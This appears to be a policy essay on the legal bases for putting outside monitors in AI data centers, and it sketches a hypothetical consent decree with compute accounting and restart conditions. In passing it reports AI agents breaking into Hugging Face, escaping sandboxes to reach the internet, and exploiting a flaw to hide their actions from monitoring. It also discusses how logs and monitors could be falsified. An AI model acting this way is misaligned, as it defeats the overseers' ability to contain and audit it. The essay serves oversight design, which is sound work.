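Each of the seven companies came under supervision through a law that already covered its business. Congress has not passed such a law for the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, a government that wanted to place an overseer inside a large American data center would have to use a state law or a federal law written for another purpose.

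| Legal basis | Breach that could trigger it | Who can act | What it reaches | Outside overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Running generators without a required permit | Federal and state governments, or private citizens | The power supply | Possible in a decree, as at Volkswagen |
| Export controls | Supplying restricted chips abroad without a license | The Commerce Department | Chips, mainly at foreign sites | Possible in a settlement, as at ZTE |
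| Consumer protection | Deceiving consumers or harming them unfairly | The FTC | The practices behind the deception or harm | Possible in an order, as at Facebook |
| Computer-intrusion law | Intentional access without authorization | Prosecutors, or the victim | AI agents and the controls that contain them | Possible in a sentence or settlement |
| State frontier-AI laws | Breaking safety-plan or reporting duties | State attorneys general | Developers of the largest models | Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
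| EU AI Act | Breach of a model provider's duties, or a serious systemic risk | The European Commission | Models on the European market | Possible if the provider offers one |

### xAI's gas turbines

A federal court is already hearing a Clean Air Act case over the power supply of a very large AI data center. The data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It draws power from gas turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued on 14 April 2026, alleging that xAI had built and run the turbine plant without the required air permits. The suit initially concerned at least 27 turbines. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

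Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in 2025 that it needed no permits, because the turbines sat on trailers and were "temporary" and "mobile". The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown rejected this argument on 30 October. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether to order xAI to turn the turbines off while the case continues.

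The Justice Department had joined the case on xAI's side and asked Brown to dismiss it, citing national security. She let the Department take part but found that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act lets the government end a citizen's lawsuit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). The ruling has substantial implications for other lawsuits over data centers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026).

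If Brown's ruling survives, neighbors could obtain a decree over a data center's power plant even when the state and federal governments both oppose the lawsuit. The Justice Department could object to a settlement between the NAACP and xAI, but it probably could not block one just by withholding its consent, under the Supreme Court's ruling on the Cleveland firefighters.

Such a decree would be narrow, since it must stay within the general scope of the complaint. An outside engineer could count turbines and measure their emissions, but would have no authority to ask what xAI trains with the electricity. For someone worried about dangerous models, the monitor would be watching the wrong hazard, much as PG&E's monitor began with gas pipelines.

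The breach may also end before a monitor could start work. xAI has said it will remove the 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and rely on a permanent plant. That plant already has a permit for 41 turbines, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). At an earlier Memphis site, xAI ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP considered unpermitted, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

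Penalties alone wouldn't hurry xAI much. TecnoAndroid reports a maximum penalty of about €107,000 a day for each violation, or €39 million for one violation lasting a year, whereas xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious because it could leave expensive chips idle, with the number depending on how much other power the data center could get.

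### Chips and the export rules

The Commerce Department suspended its export ban on ZTE on condition that the company accept audits, and it could offer the same terms to a data center company. It has already restricted exports to one such company, Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore and accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, so American suppliers need a license to export controlled goods to it.

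*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes an interim rule that Commerce issued a week earlier. It addresses a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. An operator could therefore face enforcement over its choice of customers, even if it never shipped a chip to China. Checking customers suits an outside overseer, who could examine contracts, payments and usage records.

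Export law gives the government much less leverage over a data center in Texas or Tennessee. A company that buys its chips in the United States and installs them there exports nothing, so a ban like ZTE's would not stop it from operating. Such a ban would matter more to a company with foreign sites or customers.

The government has also used export controls against AI models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it imposed controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. By the end of the month the Commerce Department had lifted all the controls, though it reserved the right to reconsider. A settlement like ZTE's would have kept the models available while an outsider checked whatever had worried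 the government.

ZTE's experience suggests that politics can also weaken this kind of threat. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until lawyers for the chipmaker Nvidia, a major supplier to Megaspeed, contacted the agents. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure.

### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). As of 1 October the agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer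 Risks*, 2026). If it finds violations, it could impose an order requiring an outside assessor, as it did with Facebook.

Deception would probably be easier to prove than unfairness. If a company falsely tells customers that it tests its models in a sealed environment, the FTC can act without an AI statute. Its order could then require an assessor to check at the data center that the test environment is sealed. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This is harder to show when the main victim of an incident is another technology company.

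Consumer protection law also suits a company that sells a chatbot to the public better than one that rents chips to developers. The latter makes few promises to consumers, and its customers have lawyers to negotiate for them.

Finding a suitable assessor could be a problem too. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, citing Reuters, reports that the FTC also expected to examine METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and would otherwise be an obvious candidate for the work.

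### Break-ins by AI agents

Computer-intrusion law applies more directly to the danger that worried people in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In September it disclosed that models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites, though it said they had reached only public information.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A court could sentence a convicted company to probation with a monitor. A victim with large enough losses can also sue for damages and an injunction, so a hacked company could negotiate a consent decree without waiting for prosecutors.

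Intent is difficult to establish because the law has no settled way of treating an AI agent's choices as its operator's intentions, and engineers who believed a test was sealed did not mean to break into anything. That defense should weaken as incidents accumulate, since managers who reuse a setup after their agents have escaped from it can hardly claim surprise, but carelessness is still not the same as intending a break-in.

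Two bills would avoid much of this problem. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act as creating grounds to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. An overseer appointed in such a case would at least examine the relevant things: the network barriers around the agents, the records of their actions, and the staff's ability to shut them off.

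### State laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the largest models directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Illinois' SB 315 also requires independent audits from 2028, so an outsider would review a developer even without an accusation against it.

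These laws could also supply the legal claim for a monitor. A developer that ignored its own safety plan would have broken a statute about the same hazard the monitor would watch. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. The attorney general might also sue under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, which allows injunctions. A company facing both claims might well prefer to settle and accept a monitor.

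But the duties fall on developers, so a company that rents its data center to a developer has no safety plan of its own to violate. If the developer's models were dangerous, a monitor could work inside the developer's business and still have no right to inspect the data center owner's.

Congress may also override these laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would move regulation of what all three cover to the federal level. By November, Trahan was revising the bill to replace only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

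### Binding commitments under the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act resembles a consent decree more closely than anything in the American AI laws. It lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also ask the provider to take measures to reduce that risk.

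Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. No judge has to approve the commitments and the provider doesn't have to have broken any law, so this process avoids the hardest requirement for an American decree.

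A provider could offer a monitor among its commitments, although the article does not mention one. The Commission has long experience with monitoring trustees, which companies often accept when they make commitments in competition cases. Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

The Commission's power applies to the model and its availability on the European market. The Commission could block a model from European customers, but the American data center that trained it could continue training the next one. Losing those customers is still a serious threat to a company with large European sales.

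Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets it fine a provider for failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, but does not separately list breaking a commitment that the Commission made binding. A provider might exploit that gap, so a careful Commission would state the consequences of a breach in its decision.

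### What a court order would add to voluntary promises

Companies can also let outsiders in without any legal case. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of control:

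1. It monitors its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes.
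4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor would check controls the company had designed, much as PwC did at Facebook. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common, government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Two companies could both keep their promise even if one hired a much stricter auditor than the other.

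When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" so. A court order could give the government a say in choosing the auditor, set the standard in advance, and require each report to go to the government and the company at the same time. The court could also hold the company in contempt if it failed to fix the problems the auditor found.

Signing the accord may still have some legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor checked its controls but never hired one, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC would find it much harder to challenge a company that hired a weak auditor, because the promise is so general.

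Anthropic made a different promise in September 2026, to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Like the consultants who were in Abbott's plant every week, an embedded evaluator could learn things that a periodic auditor would miss. A court order would mainly make the evaluator's position more secure, because the company could not end the evaluator's access after an unwelcome finding and the evaluator would have a judge or agency to report to.

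Under a court order, however, engineers may speak less freely to a monitor whose notes could reach a judge, and lawyers may start withholding documents, as Volkswagen's did. For a company with a clean record, the voluntary arrangement might therefore reveal more. After a serious breach, the government has less reason to rely on the company's goodwill, and the protection of an order is probably worth some lost candor.

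### Licensing proposals and the choice between a monitor and a shutdown

The accord's signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced, would turn several of them into legal duties. It would require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit and bar them from making the auditor's pay depend on the results. The Attorney General could sue developers that violated these duties for an injunction, which is the kind of claim a consent decree needs.

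The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private firm federally licensed to judge whether they are controlling catastrophic risks. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The firm would in effect be a permanent monitor, required even if the developer had not broken any rules. Because the developer would hire the firm, its honesty would depend largely on the licensing system.

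The bill also contains a weak form of licensing. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement, but the statement covers only ownership, addresses and contacts. Operating without one would cost $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, the bill's threshold for a large developer.

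The bill's strongest power is an emergency order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The summary does not mention a monitor as an alternative to suspension, but the word "restrict" seems to leave room for one. The Secretary could presumably require an outside expert's certificate before a full restart, as the FDA did at Sturgis.

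The time limits would make it difficult to use these orders for monitoring. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Verification of one Millstone reactor took much longer than 90 days. If a monitor reduced the risk, the Secretary might lose the legal basis for renewing the order before anyone knew whether the improvement would last.

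Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. The government could, for example, appoint a temporary monitor with the right to test whether a developer had fixed known weaknesses. An official would also find it easier to appoint a monitor than to halt a valuable model.

A much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans at most intellectual tasks and require government authorization to develop or distribute other advanced models. The bill would halt work on models that take more than 10^25 operations to train until the authorization system was running, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new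 bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that a new federal department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, and that companies could lose their authorization. The article does not list a monitor among the sanctions.

Both bills were still in committee that autumn, and bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce his then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will control both chambers, but a Republican president could veto what they pass.

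These bills regulate models and developers. In 2023, Microsoft proposed something closer to a facility license, under which the most capable models would run only in licensed data centers. Such a license would cover a company that rents out machines but trains no models. It could also make an overseer a condition of operating, so the agency wouldn't first need to find a violation of an unrelated law.

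The NRC had this kind of power at Millstone and used it to order outside reviews instead of revoking the license. An agency with the power to suspend can often accept a monitor instead, even if its statute doesn't mention one. But writing the option into the law would be safer. Otherwise a company could dispute the agency's authority to impose a monitor, and officials who feared the cost of a shutdown might do nothing.

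## What a decree for an AI data center would contain

Suppose a company owns one data center with 100,000 AI chips and rents them to customers. Suppose also that Congress has passed a law that bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations without a permit and requires data center operators to report any such run at their sites. Congress has not passed such a law so far. One customer trained a model above the limit without a permit, and the company's managers knew but did not report it. The government therefore has a legal claim against the company, which accepts a consent decree instead of going to trial.

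A site of this size is realistic. OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Also assume that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and earns $2 an hour. Real speeds and prices vary, and the results below would change in proportion. The site then earns $4.8 million a day. The customer used 25,000 chips, so its run took 116 days and earned the operator about $139 million. Another 60,000 chips run finished models for the public, and the remaining 15,000 do small training jobs.

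### What stops and what continues

When the judge signs the decree, all training at the site stops, because the operator can't yet show what each job is. The decree forbids anyone to run, copy or change the prohibited model. It also forbids deleting records, which Volkswagen's employees did. Abbott's decree required the company to destroy recalled formula under FDA supervision. Supervised deletion of the model would achieve less, because the customer may already have copied it to another site.

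The operator also may not move chips out of the building without permission. Otherwise it could ship 25,000 chips to a site the decree doesn't cover. In Abbott's decree, the US District Court for the Western District of Michigan similarly required the company to give FDA 45 business days' notice and get its written agreement before transferring production equipment to another plant.

Existing customer services resume first, or never stop, and large training runs resume last. As at Sturgis, the conditions get stricter at each stage.

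| Stage | What may run | Condition | Who must approve | Revenue still lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing customer services (60,000 chips) | The expert reports that these chips cannot join a large training cluster | Nobody | $1.92 million |
| 2 | Small training jobs (15,000 more) | The expert certifies the job records and customer files | The agency, within 5 business days | $1.2 million |
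| 3 | Large training runs with a permit (the last 25,000) | The expert certifies the whole site, and an executive signs an affidavit | The agency, within 20 business days | None |

The condition for the first stage can work because a finished model usually runs on a small group of chips, while a large training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The operator can therefore cut the network links between groups and keep customers' services running. Any service that the operator can't separate in this way stops until it can be separated.

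Running a finished model can still be dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a cybersecurity evaluation. The first stage should therefore cover only the models and tools that customers were already using, and the agency should be able to exclude any of them.

For the second stage, the decree needs a numerical definition of "small". A limit of 10^24 operations, 1% of the legal threshold, would let a customer use 1,000 chips for about a month. The limit should apply to all of a customer's jobs combined, or a customer could split one large run into a hundred small ones.

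Staging makes the decree much cheaper for the operator. A 20-business-day review lasts 28 calendar days and would cost about $134 million if the whole site stood idle, but about $34 million if only the last 25,000 chips did. The operator could reduce the cost further by renting its idle chips to customers who only want to run finished models, whereas Abbott could not use an idle formula dryer to make something else. Renting out the chips is good for the public but weakens the agency's leverage, since an operator with plenty of other customers might not care when large training resumes.

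### What the expert has to certify

Before large training runs resume, the expert would certify five things to the operator and the agency at the same time:

1. Every chip is where the inventory places it, and the building holds no others.
2. The operator's records account for nearly all the chip-hours of the past year.
3. No other prohibited run took place in that year.
4. The operator has corrected whatever kept its managers from reporting the run.
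5. Staff can stop any job quickly, which the expert has tested without warning.

The second item depends on how much computing could go unexplained before it could hide a prohibited run. One hundred thousand chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million, or 8% of the total. If the expert can account for 99%, the remaining 1% is too small to hide a whole run. But if the law set its limit at 10^25 operations, a run of that size would need only 0.8%, and the expert would have to account for more than 99.2%. Faster chips would also reduce the share a run needs, so a decree with a fixed standard such as "99% of chip-hours" could become too weak when the operator replaced its hardware.

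Experts call this kind of bookkeeping compute accounting, and it isn't yet mature. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. The first takes a few weeks and accepts most of what the company says. The second takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence, but could still miss an undisclosed training run. An auditor could expect to find large hidden runs only at the third level, with full access over several years, and smaller ones only at the fourth. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues considered the third level possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon.

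The certificate in this example would require something close to the third level, which may not be available when the judge signs. But those levels describe audits of a whole company and everything its models might do. An expert answering one question about one building has a much easier job. The decree also freezes the site first, so the expert can count chips and test records while little is changing.

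*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses three options for a company that fails a review. The company could delay nothing, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies in every area. Even the paper's most comprehensive version of a review uses the second option. But the paper is written for companies that volunteer for review, and the government has less reason to be flexible with an operator that concealed a prohibited run. A sensible compromise is to require full compliance on chips, records and shutdown controls, and to set a deadline for lesser matters such as staff training.

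The operator will also change its software far more often than Abbott changes its sanitation plan. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want certificates to lapse when something important changes. Under Abbott's decree, when the expert or auditor decides that a plan needs revising, that person certifies the changes and Abbott sends FDA the new version within 24 hours. FDA does not have to approve it first. A compute decree could use this procedure for changes to the network, the logging system and the software that assigns jobs, and exempt other changes.

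### What a monitor could check

After the restart, a monitor takes over from the expert. The monitor would have five main sources of evidence, none of them sufficient alone.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether all the chips are present | Says nothing about how customers use them | High, with cameras and repeat counts |
| Power draw | How busy the site is | Training and serving can use similar amounts | High for total activity, low for its purpose |
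| Job scheduler and network records | Which chips worked together, for whom and for how long | Someone with access could alter or disable them | High if the monitor receives a live copy, otherwise moderate |
| Customer identity files | Who rents the chips | A customer may be a front or may resell access | Moderate at best |
| Staff interviews | Who knew about a job and what they did | People may be afraid or may not know | Uneven, but sometimes the only evidence |

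The inventory is the easiest to check. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it highly feasible to watch everything that enters and leaves a data center, probably with the fences and cameras already there. It also suggests that inspectors install their own cameras inside and point them at the chips. To find chips that the operator never declared, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a method used by nuclear inspectors, who compare a building with its design to look for hidden rooms. It adds that the site's suppliers may have useful records of what they delivered.

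Inspections like these need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but points out that they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring of a site.

The electricity company can supply continuous power readings, which would be hard for the operator to falsify. If a chip and its share of the cooling use 1.4 kilowatts at full load, 25,000 busy chips need about 35 megawatts. An operator that claimed those chips were idle would have to explain most of that power use. The readings are much less useful for determining what busy chips are doing. They are also harder to interpret at a site that mixes older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

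Records from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, are the most informative source. They list each job's owner, size and length. Network records show how much data the chips exchanged, so a job that the operator labels "customer service" would stand out if it kept 20,000 chips in constant contact. Some modern training is harder to recognize because the model attempts millions of tasks, and for much of that time the chips do the same work as when they serve customers.

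Employees could falsify these records, and AI agents might be able to as well. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitor should therefore receive the records as the system creates them and store them where neither the operator nor its models can change them.

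Identity files are weaker evidence because a well-funded front company could pass, though they can expose a customer that is under sanctions or has no visible source of money. The monitor would use them mainly to link accounts that appear separate, so that it can add up one customer's jobs.

In the example, managers knew about the prohibited run, so an engineer or salesperson probably did too. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about compliance problems they had not reported to senior management, but warn that employees may censor themselves. Abbott had to hold meetings within 15 business days to explain the decree to everyone it covered. A compute operator should do the same and tell staff how to reach the monitor privately. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose, for their highest level of assurance, rewarding people who disclose unaccounted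 computing.

Comparing the sources gives the best protection. An operator that wanted to hide a second run would have to falsify the scheduler records so that they matched the power readings, and keep every engineer quiet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar combination for international use, with identity checks on cloud customers, measurements from the chips, site audits and possibly energy monitoring.

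### When the operator can't see its customers' work

Some operators could not supply scheduler records because they rent out whole machines, and the customer installs its own scheduler and encrypts its data. The operator may know only that the customer has 25,000 chips and pays on time. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for companies that develop frontier models, and they exclude companies that only host someone else's training.

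The decree wouldn't bind customers who didn't sign it, but the operator could change its contracts to require customers to declare every large job and let the monitor inspect the records. Customers who refused would have to accept a limit on how many chips they could connect.

Such a limit can be enforced without anyone reading the customer's data. The operator controls the network cables and switches, so it can enforce the limit from outside the customer's machines, and the monitor can check the cabling in person. A customer with 2,000 connected chips would need about four years to complete a prohibited run, so the model would probably be out of date before it was finished.

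A determined customer could rent 2,000 chips from each of a dozen operators and train one model across all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that developers are getting better at training over many smaller clusters, and suggests that whistleblowers and the tracking of chips from the factory onward would still work against such training. A decree over one building can only ensure that its operator doesn't supply most of the chips.

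### Customers' secrets and model weights

A monitor inside the data center would be close to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are among the most valuable files in the industry. Someone who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

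Outside reviewers pose a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to reach banking data that Capital One stored in the cloud. They also cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

The monitor in this example has little need for the model's weights. The size and length of a job show whether it broke the limit, and those figures reveal much less than the model, the training data or a customer's messages. The decree could give the monitor these figures automatically and require a written reason for any request for more. If the monitor had to examine a model, it could do so on a machine at the site that has no outside connection and logs every file opened.

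Even the size and timing of computing jobs can be commercially sensitive, since a rival might use them to infer when a company will release its next model. Homewood and colleagues recommend separating reviewers' duties so that no one person sees everything, and having reviewers read documents in controlled rooms. Brundage and colleagues suggest "clean teams", a practice from company mergers in which the people who see confidential information stay out of any decision where it could create a conflict of interest. They also describe a test in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected areas of Nvidia chips to keep both the model and the evaluator's questions private. So far this method has worked only on small systems outside commercial use.

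Industry might use confidentiality to resist inspection altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect their trade secrets. It recommends limiting data center inspections to the largest clusters. The operator should also be able to take disputes to a neutral person, an option Volkswagen's settlements lacked. A retired judge required to rule within two business days could settle most disputes without stopping the monitor's work.

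### Finding people to do the work

Few people understand very large clusters, and many of them learned at the companies they would have to supervise. According to Brundage and colleagues, many experts own shares in frontier AI companies, and former employees of private companies can't always sell theirs at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company under audit, but let recent employees of AI companies work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. They also doubt that AI auditors could follow a rule common in other fields, under which a firm is too dependent on any client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees, because there are too few frontier developers to spread the work around.

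Homewood and colleagues list large accounting firms, AI evaluation groups, security auditors and law firms among those that could take part, and they favor combining them. PwC's record at Facebook is a reason not to let an accounting firm lead alone. Monitoring this decree would depend most on network engineers and computer forensics specialists, who can tell whether someone has altered a log. They should be easier to find than researchers who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and more of them work outside the AI industry.

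The shortage of qualified experts gets worse if the decree, unlike Abbott's, forbids the expert who certified the site from becoming its monitor. Using separate teams for certification and monitoring would be better, but there may not be two good ones. If there aren't, it would be acceptable for one firm to do both jobs while a small second team repeats a random sample of its checks. The agency would choose both teams and pay them from money the operator deposits.

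Fees should not be an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that the two highest levels of audit would cost several million dollars a year. Five million dollars would be about 0.3% of this site's $1.75 billion annual revenue.

### What triggers a new stop

A computing job that grows past its declared size is the closest equivalent to a positive test for bacteria at Sturgis. OpenAI already has an internal rule that could serve as a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that when the company's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

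The decree would send the same alert to the monitor, so that the operator could not quietly decide that everything was fine. It would have three automatic triggers:

1. A job exceeds its declared size, or the total for one customer passes the limit.
2. Records stop arriving or don't match the power readings.
3. Chips go missing or appear without notice.

Under the second trigger, a missing record would itself stop work, whereas a skipped swab at Abbott did not.

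The stop should apply first to the job or customer involved and extend to the whole site only if the operator can't identify the source. Large training jobs save their progress regularly, so a pause delays them but loses little work. Stopping 25,000 chips for 30 minutes would cost $25,000. If the operator then had to wait 15 business days for permission to restart, as Abbott might, the same alarm would cost about $25 million. Managers would then have a strong reason to set the alarm thresholds so high that the alarms rarely went off. The monitor should therefore be able to approve a restart after a false alarm, and the agency should be able to reverse that decision.

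Monitoring would use some of the site's chips. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring system, which also examines what models are doing, adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (inference means running a model, not changing it). If the decree required a similar system for models using 10,000 chips, monitoring would use another 2,000, worth $96,000 a day. Checking only the size of jobs should use far fewer chips.

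The daily damages need to be much higher than Abbott's. Abbott's $30,000 a day would be about 0.6% of this site's revenue, and the $5 million annual cap would equal 25 hours of revenue. The cap would be less than 4% of what the operator earned from the prohibited run, so the operator could pay the maximum and keep nearly all the money. A better decree would charge twice the rent on the chips involved, with no annual cap. For 25,000 chips, that comes to $2.4 million a day.

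### How quickly OpenAI restarted

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show how quickly an AI company can restart when no outside party has to approve the restart. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. It moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

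OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued. The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, more than five weeks after the July shutdown. OpenAI chose much the same order as the hypothetical decree, with customers' services first and the largest training run last.

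OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models, and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws, resumed training on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October.

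Two weeks and 11 days are both shorter than the 28 calendar days that the agency could take just to read the expert's report. At a site like the one in the example, 17 more idle days for 25,000 chips would cost about $20 million. But OpenAI's experience also suggests the benefit of requiring approval from an outside expert, who would have no schedule to protect. OpenAI decided for itself that its new requirements were good enough to restart the largest run in August, and the September escape came about three weeks later. The two events may have involved different systems, and an outside expert might have missed the error too.

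METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026, but they had no power over the restart. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October. By then, training had already been running for three weeks. Under the decree, the expert would have to repeat each attack and confirm that it failed before training resumed. This could take days instead of weeks, because repeating a known attack gives a clear result.

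The agency could shorten its review by starting earlier. If the expert worked at the site from the first day and sent in each part of the certificate as it was ready, the agency might need only five business days at the end. With 25,000 chips idle, that week would cost $8.4 million. To work that fast, the agency would need its own engineers, as the NRC had at Millstone. Without them, a short deadline would mostly produce refusals or careless approvals.

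### How the decree ends

Abbott's five-year minimum would be a long time for a data center, which may replace most of its chips in that period. A minimum of two years would be reasonable if a serious violation restarts the two years and the decree covers any site the operator moves its large training jobs to. The decree should also provide for any expansion the operator already plans.

A clean record could also mean that the monitor missed a hidden run, so the agency should test the system by renting chips through a customer that the operator doesn't know is working for the government. That customer would connect 3,000 chips and exceed its declared job size for three days. The rent would be $432,000, and the job would be far too small to produce a dangerous model. If neither the operator nor the monitor noticed, the decree should continue whatever the audits concluded. The highest level of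 assurance in Brundage and colleagues' framework includes similar attacks on the monitoring system.

The operator would ask the court for release after it had gone two years without a violation and caught, say, four such tests in a row. The visits and interviews would then end. Because violations at other companies returned to their old level once the monitor left, the automatic records could continue to go to the agency for another three years, at little cost.
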